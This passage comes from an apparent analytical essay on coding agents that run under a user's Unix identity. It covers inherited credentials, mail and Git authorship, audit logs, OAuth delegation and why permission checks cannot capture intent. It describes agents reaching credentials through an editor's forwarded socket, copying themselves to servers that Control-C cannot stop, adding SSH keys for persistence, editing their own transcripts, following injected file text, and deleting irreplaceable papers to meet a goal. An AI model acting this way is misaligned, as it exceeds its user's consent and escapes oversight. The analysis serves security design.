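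Permission bits apply to this local socket, as they do to Docker's, but Huang writes that any process running under his uid could access it. He tested one tmux session, which he had started over the VS Code connection. VS Code puts the path of its Git socket in the environment of the terminals it opens, and programs started from those terminals inherit it, which would explain how Git found the socket. A process started another way could probably still find it by listing the directory.

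Huang asked OpenClaw for the repository by name, so the test shows what the agent could reach, not that it would have misused the access. The agent's uid, its own token and the task stayed the same between the two requests. Its authority grew because its user opened an editor for a reason unrelated to the agent.

A list of an agent's credentials made when it starts may be out of date an hour later. Huang names other tools that pass on logins for convenience, including agent forwarding, cloud providers' command-line programs, Docker's credential stores and Kubernetes configurations. Ana might log in to her company's cloud at nine in the morning for an eight-hour session. An agent that has been running under her uid since the previous day can then use the cloud until five, and a command that failed during the night may work when the agent tries it again.

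People who type their own commands usually know which logins are active and can take them into account. An agent that runs for weeks may keep retrying a task while its user logs in and out of other services. Huang suggests signing out of Copilot on the agent's machine, or moving the agent to a machine that isn't used for programming. He adds that opening a fresh editor window may help isolate the login, but the socket still exists while the editor is connected. He would prefer credential helpers that respect the boundaries between processes.

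### Softbots on the internet

The softbots of the 1990s also used remote machines. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the Internet Softbot, which came out of the same project as Rodney. It acted through ordinary file commands and through `ftp`, which transfers files between machines, `telnet`, which logs in to a remote machine, and `mail`. It gathered information from internet services such as archie, gopher and netfind.

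The user described a result, and the softbot worked out which services to contact, so the user didn't have to know the services existed. If a user asked for all of one researcher's technical reports that were not already on the local disk, the softbot would work out which ones were missing and fetch them with `ftp`. To find somebody's email address with netfind, it needed to know where the person worked, so it might first search bibliographic databases for a report that named the institution.

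Much of this access needed no credentials, because public file servers let anybody log in as `anonymous`. For private accounts, `ftp` could read login names and passwords from `.netrc` in the user's home directory. It would not use a password from that file if other users could read the file, much as SSH now does with private keys. A softbot that ran `ftp` under the user's uid could use the saved passwords.

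Etzioni and colleagues end their list of the properties that make a program a softbot with "mobility and cloning": a softbot can log in to another machine, copy itself there and start a new process in Lisp, the programming language it ran in. They add that the softbots they had built so far had only a small subset of the listed properties. The passage describes a design goal, and they treat logging in elsewhere as an ordinary part of what a Unix program can do for its user.

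A coding agent with Ana's SSH key could make the same move with a few commands. It would need to copy only the framework, since the language model usually runs on its provider's computers. The copy would need a credential for the model, which the agent could take from Ana's files. Pressing Control-C on the laptop would not stop the copy once it was running in the background on the server under uid 5012, so Ana would have to log in to the server and end it there.

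### Machines that accepted an identity on trust

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a program often needed no key or password to access another machine. Berkeley's version of Unix had introduced `rlogin`, for logging in to another machine, and `rsh`, for running a single command there. Both sent the user's local name and the name of the remote account they wanted to use. The remote machine looked up the sender's address in `/etc/hosts.equiv`, a list of trusted machines. If the sender was listed and the two names matched, the remote machine let the user in without a password.

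`rlogin` ran with superuser rights, through the set-user-ID bit, so that it could use a port below 1024 for its own end of the connection. The remote machine accepted the user name only if the connection came from such a port. The kernel reserved these ports for the superuser, so an ordinary user could not write a program that impersonated another user. In effect, the remote machine trusted the sending machine's superuser to identify its users correctly.

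This was reasonable while a few administrators ran all the machines. It failed when people had their own workstations and were the superuser on them. Anyone who controlled a trusted machine could create an account called `ana` on it and log in as Ana on every machine that trusted it. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the internet in November 1988, spread partly by using these trust lists.

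Ana could also extend the trust herself, by listing machines and users in a file called `.rhosts` in her home directory. Any program running under her uid could add a line to it and let somebody in without a password. The modern equivalent is SSH's list of public keys that can be used to log in to an account. An agent with Ana's uid can add a key to that list, and the key keeps working after the agent exits.

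Sun Microsystems' Network File System (NFS), from the mid-1980s, went further and sent the uid itself. It makes a directory on a server appear as part of the file system on other machines, called clients. When one of Ana's processes opens a file in that directory, the client's kernel sends a request with her uid, her main group and up to 16 other groups. The server checks these numbers against the file's permission bits. In the traditional form of the protocol, the request contains no evidence that the numbers are true.

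The scheme therefore depends on every machine using the same numbers. If uid 1000 is Ana on the client and Carla on the server, Ana's processes can access Carla's files as their owner. The scheme also depends on every client's superuser being trustworthy. Servers commonly treat requests from uid 0 as coming from an account with almost no rights, but this doesn't protect Ana, because a client's superuser can start a process with Ana's uid and send requests as her.

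Where machines shared home directories through NFS and trusted one another's logins, a softbot could have skipped most of the steps Etzioni and colleagues describe. Its program files would already have been available on the other machine, and a single `rsh` command would have started a copy there under the same user's account.

Later versions of NFS can require cryptographic proof of the user's identity, usually through Kerberos, a login system that issues temporary tickets. A client's superuser can then no longer impersonate Ana just by using her uid. But Ana's programs need access to her ticket after she logs in. On many systems, the ticket is stored in a file owned by her uid, 1000, and NFS uses it for any process with that uid, including her agent.

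## Mail, authorship and logs: acting in the user's name

When Ana's agent emails Ben, he sees her name as the sender. The agent doesn't need to forge this, because the mail software determines the sender from the uid, and the agent runs under Ana's.

### How a local message gets its sender

A Unix program can send mail by running `sendmail` and passing it the text of a message. Mail systems such as Postfix supply their own version of the command. The Postfix version gets the real uid of its process from the kernel, looks it up in the list of accounts and uses the matching login name as the sender. For uid 1000, the sender is `ana`, and Postfix adds the mail domain. Postfix normally takes her full name from the same list.

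A message has two sender addresses. Mail systems report delivery problems to the envelope sender, while Ben's mail program displays the `From` field in the message header. The calling program can change both. According to the Postfix manual, the option `-f` sets the envelope sender and `-F` sets the full name, which Postfix uses only if the message has no `From` field. A program that writes its own `From` field can put any name in it.

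The uid therefore determines only the default sender. An agent running under Ana's uid sends mail as Ana by default, but it could change the settings and sign as Ben. Postfix accepts any envelope sender from any local user by default, though administrators have been able to restrict this since version 3.6. It also writes the uid into a `Received` line, which mail systems add to the header to record a message's route, and the options don't affect that line.

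Much the same happens when an agent sends mail through Ana's provider using her stored password. The provider checks the password and accepts the message as hers.

### One message from a softbot

One of Rodney's sample requests is to send mail when a user called Neal logs in to a machine called june. Etzioni and colleagues wrote it with a variable named `?self`, which Rodney fills in with its own current user, and the message goes to that user. If Ana ran Rodney on a modern system with Postfix, the message would travel as follows:

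1. Rodney's goal manager, the component that keeps track of requests, regularly checks whether Neal is active on june. When he logs in, it starts the `send-mail` action with Ana as the recipient and the text "Neal logged in."
2. The executor passes a mail command to the shell, which starts the mail program with uid 1000.
3. The mail program runs `sendmail`, which looks up 1000 and finds `ana`.
4. Postfix adds the missing parts of the header and delivers the message to Ana's mailbox.
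5. Ana's screen shows a message from Ana to Ana.

The stored message would look roughly like this:

```
Received: by laptop.example.org (Postfix, from userid 1000)
        id 5C1E240A2B; Thu, 3 Dec 2026 09:14:02 +0000
To: ana@example.org
From: Ana <ana@example.org>

Neal logged in.
```

Nothing in it mentions Rodney. Ana can guess where it came from because she made the request, but other recipients have less information. Etzioni and Weld discuss the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". The Internet Softbot looks up the Mitchells at Carnegie Mellon University and asks the user to choose if there are several. It then selects every memo about the budget that doesn't contain the word "draft" and decides how to send them. If one of those memos was confidential, Mitchell couldn't tell from the header that a program had picked it.

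### The "From" and "Sender" fields

Mail standards have long distinguished the person behind a message from the person or program that sends it. David Crocker's *Standard for the Format of ARPA Internet Text Messages* (1982), usually called RFC 822, assigns the `From` field to the person "who wished this message to be sent". The `Sender` field contains the "authenticated identity of the AGENT (person, system or process)" that sends the message. If a program sent a letter for Ana, `From` could therefore name Ana and `Sender` the program.

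Crocker also wrote that "computer programs cannot be held accountable for their behavior", and strongly recommended that when a program sends a message, the `Sender` field include the human responsible for the program. He added that a shared login name would not be adequate on its own, and Ana and her agent share one.

Peter Resnick's *Internet Message Format* (2008), or RFC 5322, changed the wording:

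| | RFC 822 | RFC 5322 |
|---|---|---|
| `From` | the person who wished the message to be sent | the person or system responsible for writing it |
| `Sender` | the authenticated person, system or process that sends it | the mailbox of the agent responsible for transmitting it |
| Program-generated mail | `Sender` should include the responsible human | no such recommendation |

RFC 5322 gives the example of a secretary who sends a message for someone else. The secretary's address goes in `Sender` and the author's in `From`.

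Suppose Ana tells her agent to decline Ben's invitation politely, and its language model writes the email. Her address belongs in `From` under RFC 822, because she wanted the email sent. Under RFC 5322, one could reasonably argue for the agent's address instead, since the agent wrote the text. That argument is weaker if Ana dictated the main points, and RFC 5322 has no rule for how much she must contribute to count as the author.

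The question seldom comes up in practice, because both fields hold mail addresses and the agent's only address is Ana's. Both standards advise omitting `Sender` when the two fields would be identical, so a message with only Ana's name on it looks normal. To appear separately, the agent would need its own address, such as the mail aliases that some agents at Bell Labs had.

Even a separate address would be weak evidence of who sent a message unless somebody verified it. Local mail software can check the uid, but Ana and the agent share the same one, and a remote server usually can't check it at all. Some mail programs, such as Outlook, can display a message as sent by one person "on behalf of" another, but many hide the `Sender` field. DMARC, a check that large mail providers have used since the 2010s, looks for evidence that the domain in the `From` field authorised the message, and ignores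 `Sender`. If the agent sends its letter through Ana's employer's server, the letter passes because it came from the employer's domain.

### Git authorship

The version control system Git saves changes to a project as commits. Each commit has an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the project's history. If Ana mails Ben a change and he applies it, Ana is the author and Ben is the committer. These roles correspond roughly to the `From` and `Sender` fields of an email.

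Git normally takes both names from a settings file in the user's home directory, where Ana entered her name and email address when she set up Git. Environment variables such as `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME` override the file. Git uses the account's name only if it finds nothing else. When an agent runs `git commit` under Ana's uid, Git reads her settings and records her as both author and committer. The agent could also name Ben as the author with the `--author` option, and Git would not check whether he was involved.

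Many coding agents add a line at the end of the commit message:

```
Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.org>
```

Git treats this line as ordinary text, but GitHub displays the agent as a co-author. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has added such a line by default, and users can turn it off. The line shows that an agent took part, but not which code the agent wrote or whether Ana read it before the commit. A commit without the line may still come from an agent.

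When someone pushes commits, GitHub checks that their credential allows writing to the repository. It doesn't require the commit's author to be the person pushing it, and it links the commit to an account by the author email address recorded in it. If Ben pushes a commit with Ana's address in that field, GitHub shows her picture beside it.

Ana can prevent this confusion by signing her commits with a private key. GitHub marks a commit as verified if the signature matches a key registered to the committer's account. Ben can't sign commits as Ana because he doesn't have her key. But if Ana has set Git to sign automatically and `ssh-agent` holds the decrypted key, her agent's commits get the same mark as hers.

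By contrast, GitHub's cloud-based Copilot agent is the author of its commits, and the person who requested the work is the co-author. This is possible because Copilot has its own identity on GitHub.

### What the system log can show

The Linux audit system can record system calls in a log that only the superuser can change. It uses one more user number, the login identity, which audit records call `auid`. The login software sets this number when Ana logs in, and child processes inherit it through `fork`. It stays the same if she later becomes another user with `su` or `sudo`, and an ordinary process can't change it once it is set.

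The audit system records file operations only if an administrator has asked for them in advance. This rule covers deletions by any process that descends from Ana's login:

```
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S unlink,unlinkat -F auid=1000 -k ana-delete
```

Suppose the agent then deletes one of her letters. A shortened record, with invented values, looks like this:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1796306710.482:7316): syscall=263 success=yes
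  ppid=940 pid=951 auid=1000 uid=1000 euid=1000 tty=pts0 ses=3
  comm="rm" exe="/usr/bin/rm" key="ana-delete"
type=CWD msg=audit(1796306710.482:7316): cwd="/home/ana/project"
type=PATH msg=audit(1796306710.482:7316): item=1
  name="/home/ana/letters/letter.txt" ouid=1000 nametype=DELETE
```

The long number is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, or 14:05:10 UTC on 3 December 2026. System call 263 is `unlinkat`, a variant of `unlink`. An investigator can see that process 951 was running `/usr/bin/rm`, that it deleted the letter, and that it descended from Ana's login. The terminal, `pts0`, is weak evidence that she typed the command, because child processes inherit the terminal too.

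The parent process is more useful. If another rule has recorded each program as it started, the investigator can look up process 940 and find the agent. Linux reuses process numbers, so the investigator must check that the record refers to the same process. If the agent is a script, the `exe` field contains only the interpreter, such as `/usr/bin/python3`, and the investigator needs the recorded arguments to identify the script.

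The chain of parent processes can also mislead. Huang's agent restarted a program by sending a command to an existing tmux session, so the command's parent was the session's shell, just as if Huang had typed it. If a background command outlives its parent, Linux gives it a new parent, usually the system's first process. The login identity survives both changes, but it is 1000 in every case. An agent that starts as a system service when the machine boots may have no login identity, even if it runs under Ana's uid.

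Even with a complete chain from `rm` back to the agent, the investigator doesn't know what Ana wanted. She may have told the agent to delete this letter. She may have asked it to tidy the project, and the agent chose to delete the letter. Or the agent may have read a file containing "delete the old letters" and followed the words as if they came from her (prompt injection). The audit record could be the same in all three cases.

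Coding agents often save a transcript of the user's requests and the model's tool calls, which could answer the question. But the transcript is usually in Ana's home directory and belongs to uid 1000, so the agent can edit or delete it. The audit log is harder to tamper with, but it contains much less about the reasons for an action.

### Impersonation and delegation

A 2020 extension of OAuth distinguishes two ways for an agent to act for a user. Under impersonation, the service that receives the agent's request can identify only the user, while under delegation it can identify both the user and the agent. OAuth is a standard that lets a program use an online service for a person without having that person's password. The service instead accepts a token, a piece of data that represents the permission.

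In a delegation token, the `sub` field contains the user and the `act` field contains the party acting for the user:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.org",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" },
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796310000
}
```

A service that receives this token can let Ana delete appointments while limiting her agent to reading them, and it can log both names. Without the `act` field, the agent would look like Ana. Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* recommends delegation for agents, but accepts that older services may need impersonation. In that case, it advises using short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and having the service that issues them record the impersonation.

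*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, argues that delegation should replace impersonation. Services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log one from the user, which the paper calls a "black hole for accountability and forensics". It proposes checking each request at a point that can read both the user's and the agent's identities and write both to the log.

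An agent running under Ana's uid impersonates her in this sense, although nobody chose the setup as impersonation. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent with a local user account, as here, can impersonate the user and has broad access. It adds that this undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person cannot credibly deny an action.

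Linux can record something close to delegation. If Ana, whose uid is 1000, uses `sudo` to start her agent under a separate account with uid 1005, the agent's audit records contain `auid=1000` and `uid=1005`. The `auid` identifies the user who logged in, and the `uid` identifies the account the agent ran under. But the kernel doesn't use `auid` to check file permissions, and requests to websites include neither number.

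Delegation is also hard to maintain across several programs. An agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which hands part of that to a third. The OAuth extension allows earlier actors to be listed in nested `act` fields, but requires services to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor. According to South, there are no clear ways to narrow permissions at each step, and no popular protocol for an agent that serves a team whose members have different permissions. An agent that operates a website through Ana's logged-in browser does not use the token system at all.

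A token with both names also doesn't prove that Ana wanted a particular action. South points out that clicking a button shows fairly clearly what a user wants, whereas an agent may have to interpret a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. A token can show that Ana let the agent send mail until five o'clock, but not that she wanted it to send the budget memos to Mitchell. Asking her to approve each message would give better evidence if she read the requests. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking, which weakens the accountability approval should provide.

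### The standards work of 2025 and 2026

The OpenID Foundation published South's paper in October 2025 as a survey and an agenda, so it isn't binding. It concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls both the agent and its tools and the user is present, but are less suitable for agents that work unattended or across organisations. Companies including Microsoft and Okta were already selling identity systems for agents, but these had limited interoperability.

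The OpenID Foundation followed the paper with a submission to NIST. Its *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* describes the submission as turning the paper's analysis into concrete recommendations for US government guidance. The submission (OpenID Foundation, 2026) describes a gap between the detailed results that users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

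The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) starts from a similar idea of delegation, describing some agents as acting for a user "whose identity and intent are carried into the workflow". A Unix process inherits the user's identity but has no field for the user's intent.

NIST's own work began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, how to keep tamper-proof logs of actions and intent, and how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. The project would cover agents inside organisations, including software development agents, but not agents from untrusted outside sources.

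The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk on 10 November. NIST used the comments for its August post, which recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. For agents on a user's own machine, the post suggests a hardened framework or a sandbox. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

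According to the announcement of the November talk, the demonstration project was still only planned. It is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples, built in NIST's laboratories from commercially available products.

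## Why the permission check cannot tell intention from the agent's decision

Ana asks the agent for a result, the agent chooses commands that might produce it, and the programs those commands run make system calls. The kernel checks permissions only on the system calls. Softbots and coding agents choose their commands in very different ways, but the permission check does not include Ana's request in either design.

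### How Rodney found its commands

Rodney's makers described each Unix command to it in a planning language called UWL. A description lists the command's preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and its effects. Etzioni and colleagues separate effects that change the world, such as a new file name, from effects that only give Rodney information. For example, the command `wc`, which counts the words in a file, only returns information.

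Goals are marked in a similar way. Rodney may achieve a `satisfy` goal by any means, but it has to achieve a `find-out` goal without changing whatever it is finding out about. Suppose Ana asks how many words `draft.txt` contains. Rodney could proceed like this:

1. The planner looks for a command whose effects include a word count, and finds `wc`.
2. It adds `wc` to the plan, and the preconditions of `wc` become new goals. Rodney has to know where the file is, the file has to be readable, and Rodney has to be in the same directory.
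3. Rodney runs `ls` to find the file and `cd` to move to its directory.
4. If the file isn't readable, the planner looks for a command that makes it readable, such as `chmod`.
5. Rodney runs `wc` and reads the number from its output.

The published description of `wc` makes readability a `satisfy` goal, which is why step 4 is possible. Ana asked for a number, but the agent might also change the file's permissions.

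The planner works on one goal at a time. When it reaches a dead end, it goes back to its most recent choice and tries another option. Rodney starts with little information about the files on the machine, so it runs some commands before the plan is complete and uses their output to plan the rest. Going back to an earlier choice can't restore a file that one of those commands deleted.

Etzioni and colleagues needed the `find-out` mark because a plan can meet its goal and still be absurd. Suppose a user wants to get rid of a file called `core-dump`, and Rodney first has to find it. Without the mark, Rodney could rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump`, so that a file with the right name exists, and then delete the paper. The kernel would allow both operations because the user may write to the directory.

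### The loop in a coding agent

Nobody has to describe a coding agent's commands in advance. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's Codex works on a user's machine. The framework sends the language model a list of text items, including general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the sandbox, the working directory and the user's request. After each tool call, it adds the output to the list and sends the list again, until the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call.

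In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in `README.md`. The model's first tool call is for the shell command `cat README.md`, which the framework runs in the project directory. The text of the file becomes part of the model's next input. In a longer example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the user asks Claude to "fix the failing tests". Claude might run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. The user doesn't need to name a file or a command.

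The kernel transmits Ana's request as bytes when the framework sends it over a network connection to the model's provider. But the kernel doesn't interpret those bytes or link them to the file that `cat` opens a few seconds later.

Ordinary programs choose their own system calls too. `compress` creates a new file and deletes the original, and Ana may never have thought about either step. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) argues that agents add something new, because operating systems assume explicit requests from programs and stable intentions in users, whereas agents choose their tools dynamically. This overstates the difference, since `cat` makes the same explicit system calls whether Ana or an agent starts it.

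An agent's actions are decided later than an ordinary program's. The programmers of `compress` fixed its behaviour long before Ana ran it, so she can read the manual to find out what it does before deciding whether to run it. An agent chooses its commands after she has made her request, based on files and error messages she may not have read, and it may choose differently the next time. The difference is one of degree, because a shell script with wildcards can also delete files its user didn't expect it to. Etzioni and Weld presented the softbot's freedom to choose its actions as its main advantage over scripts, whose steps a programmer has to specify in advance.

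### Getting a disk below 90 percent

The same article uses the request "Reduce disk utilization below 90%" to show that a correct plan can be a bad one. The softbot's planner was sound, meaning that any plan it produced would achieve the goal under certain stated assumptions, but soundness does not limit a plan's side effects.

Suppose Ana's files are on a 1,000 MB disk with 940 MB in use, so the softbot has to free more than 40 MB. With invented sizes, any of these plans would do:

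| Plan | Space freed | Disk use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the compiled program files in `build` | 50 MB | 89.0% |
| Compress a 100 MB file in `data` to 45 MB | 55 MB | 88.5% |
| Copy old messages from `mail` to tape, then delete them | 60 MB | 88.0% |
| Delete the only copies of Ana's papers in `papers` | 45 MB | 89.5% |

Ana can recompile her programs, uncompress the data and restore the messages from tape, but she can't get the papers back. Etzioni and Weld had in mind this kind of loss, where a softbot deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of papers) without a backup.

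All four plans delete files, because `compress` removes the original once it has written the smaller version. Each deletion needs write and search permission on the directory. If Ana owns all four directories and their mode is 0700, the kernel makes the same calculation every time:

```
allow(1000, {1000, 2000}, 1000, 1000, 0700, 3)

0700 >> 6 = 7        3 AND NOT 7 = 0        allowed
```

The six values are the same whether the agent deletes a compiled file or a thesis. They would also be the same if Ana typed `rm papers/*` herself.

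A coding agent given this request would probably list the largest directories first and leave one called `papers` alone. If Ana kept the papers in a directory called `tmp2`, the agent would have less evidence that it should keep them.

Ana accepted a risk when she started the agent and asked for more space, and her employer may reasonably hold her responsible for the damage. Anthropic, for example, tells users of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." But accepting a risk is different from wanting the outcome, and Ana didn't consent to everything the agent might do to make space. If she gives a house-sitter her keys, she hasn't agreed to the sale of her furniture. The task limits her consent, and the agent's process credentials contain her uid but not those limits.

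Consent to individual commands is better evidence of what a user intends. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. If Ana reads `rm papers/*` and approves it, she very likely wants the papers deleted. Her approval of `make clean` is weaker evidence, because that command's effect depends on the Makefile, which the agent may have edited. In both cases the approval stays inside the agent framework, so the kernel checks permission using the same six values as before.

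### The argument in formal terms

Let a history *h* be everything that has happened up to a system call, including Ana's request, the model's outputs and the contents of the files the agent has read. Let *x(h)* be the six values that the permission check takes from that history, and *c(h)* its answer. Then:

```
c(h) = allow(x(h))

if x(h1) = x(h2), then c(h1) = c(h2)
```

Let *w(h)* be "yes" if Ana intended the operation and "no" if she didn't. In history *h1*, she told the agent to delete her papers because she has copies elsewhere. In *h2*, she asked the agent to keep disk use below 90 percent, and it chose to delete papers that exist nowhere else. Both histories end in the same `unlink` call with the same six values, so *c(h1)* equals *c(h2)*, but *w(h1)* is "yes" and *w(h2)* is "no". The check gives the same result in both histories, so that result must conflict with Ana's intention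 in one of them.

Any other function of the six values that `allow` uses would also fail to distinguish *h1* from *h2*. An additional input would help only if it differed between the two histories. If the kernel also checked the parent process, it could treat the agent's deletions differently from those Ana types herself, but it still couldn't distinguish *h1* from *h2*, because the agent issues the command in both.

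*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about defences for agents in general. Its example is a command to delete the file with ID 13, which can be routine cleanup in one context and destroy data in another. The paper uses "context" to mean the user's prompt, the agent's earlier steps, its memory, the state of its environment, the sources it has authenticated and the permissions between them. Even a sophisticated defence cannot tell the two cases apart if it examines only the action.

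The proof doesn't establish how often such pairs occur. If an agent never chose a deletion that its user would reject, *h2* would never happen. The check is still useful because the kernel stops Ana's agent from overwriting `/etc/hosts`, regardless of what anyone intended.

The argument also covers only checks limited to these inputs. Fong's *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (2004) sorts security policies by the information a monitor needs to enforce them, and proves that a monitor with less information can enforce fewer policies. One of its proofs resembles the argument above. Suppose a policy allows four operations only in the order *a, b, c, d* or *b, a, d, c*, and a monitor records which operations have taken place but not their order. After the first two operations, its record contains *a* and *b* in both cases. It has to allow *c* next for the first sequence and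 *d* for the second, so it also allows *a, b, d, c*, which the policy forbids.

Fong puts policies that need no memory at the bottom of his ordering. The Unix permission check is close to that level, because earlier events affect its result only if they changed the process's credentials or the file's attributes, for example when somebody runs `chmod`.

*Access Control Based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) proposes a model in which a program's rights depend on which code has already run and where that code came from. Such a check could allow a deletion before the agent runs a downloaded script and refuse the same deletion afterwards. It would distinguish some histories that Unix treats alike, but not *h1* from *h2* if no downloaded code had run in either.

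### What an observer can infer about purpose

A permission check with access to the whole history might still be unable to determine an action's purpose. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) studied rules such as the American requirement that hospital staff use medical records only for purposes like treatment. They argue that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. Two doctors can do the same thing for different purposes, so an auditor who observes only their behaviour can't be sure which purpose either had.

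Sometimes, however, the auditor can rule a purpose out. In the paper's example, a doctor sends a patient's record to his own private practice, which analyses X-ray images. If he sent the record before anybody had taken an X-ray, he can't have sent it for treatment, because the practice had nothing to analyse. The paper models the doctor's options as a planning problem, in which each action has a score for how well it serves the purpose. If no optimal plan for treatment includes the action, the auditor can conclude that it was not for treatment.

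The paper also excludes redundant actions, which an agent could skip and still reach its goal. This test would catch some mistakes in the disk example. If an agent deletes the compiled files and then the papers, the second deletion is redundant because the first has already brought disk usage down to 89.0 percent.

But the test passes the plan that deletes only the papers, because the deletion is necessary to that plan and serves the purpose Ana stated. An auditor who knew her exact request and every step of the agent's planning would find that the agent deleted the papers to free disk space, which is what she asked for. Ana would object because of something she left out of the request.

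### Requests that leave something out

Etzioni and Weld expected such omissions. One of their design principles was that the softbot should treat a request as "a clue or a hint" to decipher, not as a complete and correct specification. A user who didn't care which printer was used could leave out its name and ask for a printout on any free printer in the building. The softbot would then look up the list of printers and check them until it found a free one.

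Ana also left something out when she asked for disk space, but her omission mattered a great deal. The wording of a request doesn't show which omissions are harmless. The softbot could ask, but its designers also wanted it to weigh the effort of finding things out for itself against the nuisance of questions. Ana would save little work if an assistant asked her about every directory.

When Ana made her request, she may not have thought about her papers at all. In that case, she had no intention that the agent should delete them and no explicit intention that it should spare them. This complicates the formal argument, because *w(h)* may have no definite value. The natural fix is to define *w(h)* as the answer she would give if asked. That answer isn't stored on the machine, so no check can look it up. The agent has to estimate it or ask her.

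Siu and colleagues define several ideal functions that a perfect defence would need, without claiming that anyone can build them. One extracts the objective from the user's prompt, and another checks whether an action serves that objective. If the first returns "disk use below 90 percent", the second has to approve deleting the papers. It can reject the deletion only if the objective also includes "without losing anything Ana values". The same difficulty therefore arises here, mostly in the first function, which has to supply what the prompt doesn't contain.

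Siu and colleagues say that an agent can also go beyond its task without any outside instruction. In their example, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, the recipe recommends a particular pan, and the assistant adds it to the shopping cart. They call this task drift because nobody told the assistant to buy equipment, though another user might have wanted the pan.

A request that specified every detail would be unambiguous, but it would give Ana much less reason to use an agent. If she listed every file to delete, she would have written most of the `rm` command herself.

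### Doe and Drake

Programs that use a person's access against that person's wishes are much older than language models. In an example from Jordan's 1987 guide, Drake's Trojan horse could read Doe's sensitive file because it ran with Doe's identity. To copy the contents, it also had to write to `DRAKESFILE`, a file Drake owned. Drake had set that file's access list so that Doe's processes could write to it and his own could read it. If Doe had decided to give Drake a copy, the system could have received the same read and write requests.

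An agent that deletes Ana's papers without prompt injection is only partly like a Trojan horse. It runs with her identity and uses her access for something she doesn't want, but nobody has hidden a harmful routine in it or is waiting to collect the result. The command that deletes the papers may appear on her screen as it runs. Jordan's definition of a Trojan horse requires hidden functions that exploit the user's authority, so an agent that merely chooses a bad plan isn't one.

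The guide's main remedy, mandatory access control, also solves only part of the problem. It runs Doe's processes at a sensitive level and bars them from writing to files at a lower level, so the copy into `DRAKESFILE` fails. This protects secrets, but it wouldn't stop an agent at the sensitive level from deleting sensitive papers, because deleting a file moves no information to a lower level.

It is largely true historically that Unix permission bits exist to separate users, so one could argue that it is unfair to expect them to restrict a user's own programs. The formal argument doesn't imply that the kernel malfunctions, because `allow` computes exactly what its designers specified.

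Still, people who set security standards wanted more than the separation of users long before anyone built a softbot. Jordan's guide defines least privilege as giving each subject, which can be a process, only the privileges its authorised task requires. It suggests giving each process a small domain containing only the objects it needs, which would confine a Trojan horse to those objects. Mao and colleagues blame the rules that give a process its identity, not the owner's freedom to set permissions. The original purpose of the permission bits explains why they don't protect Ana's papers from her agent, but she still needs that protection.

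### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The system protected files much as Unix does. Its compiler, `FORT`, was in a directory called `SYSX` and had a special licence to write files there so that it could keep statistics in `(SYSX)STAT`. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named `(SYSX)BILL`, which contained the company's billing records. The compiler asked to open that file for writing, the system allowed it because of the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

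According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and no way to specify which one to use for each file. He considers tests the programmers might have added. The compiler could have refused all names in `SYSX`, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could have refused `(SYSX)BILL`, but other files there were sensitive too. The system's developers added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. They soon found that some applications needed more than two.

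*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

- The user does not have a particular privilege.
- The deputy has it.
- The user sends the deputy a request.
- The deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence.

In Hardy's case, the privilege was writing to `(SYSX)BILL`. In Ana's case, she is the user, her agent is the deputy, and the privilege is deleting her papers. Ana is allowed to delete her own papers, so the first condition fails, and an agent that chooses the destructive plan on its own is not a confused deputy.

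The system call from Hardy's story wouldn't help such an agent either, because the compiler had two authorities to choose from and Ana's agent has only Ana's. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, notes that today's agents have no principal separate from the user.

Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, in the older sense of an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and gives the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, much as the shell passes `cat` an open file descriptor. Ana could do the same for an agent that converts one document into another. For an agent deleting files from her disk, she would first have to decide which files it may delete or which directories it may delete from, and that is a large part of the work she wanted to hand over.

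A genuine confused deputy can arise when other people give the agent orders. Suppose Ana's agent also answers her colleagues in a chat channel, and Ben asks it for the contents of Ana's diary. Ben can't read the diary but the agent can, so if it complies, all four conditions hold. Siu and colleagues give a similar example of an employee who asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The fairly clear remedy in these cases, at least in principle, is for the agent to act with the permissions of the person who asked.

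### Instructions planted in a file

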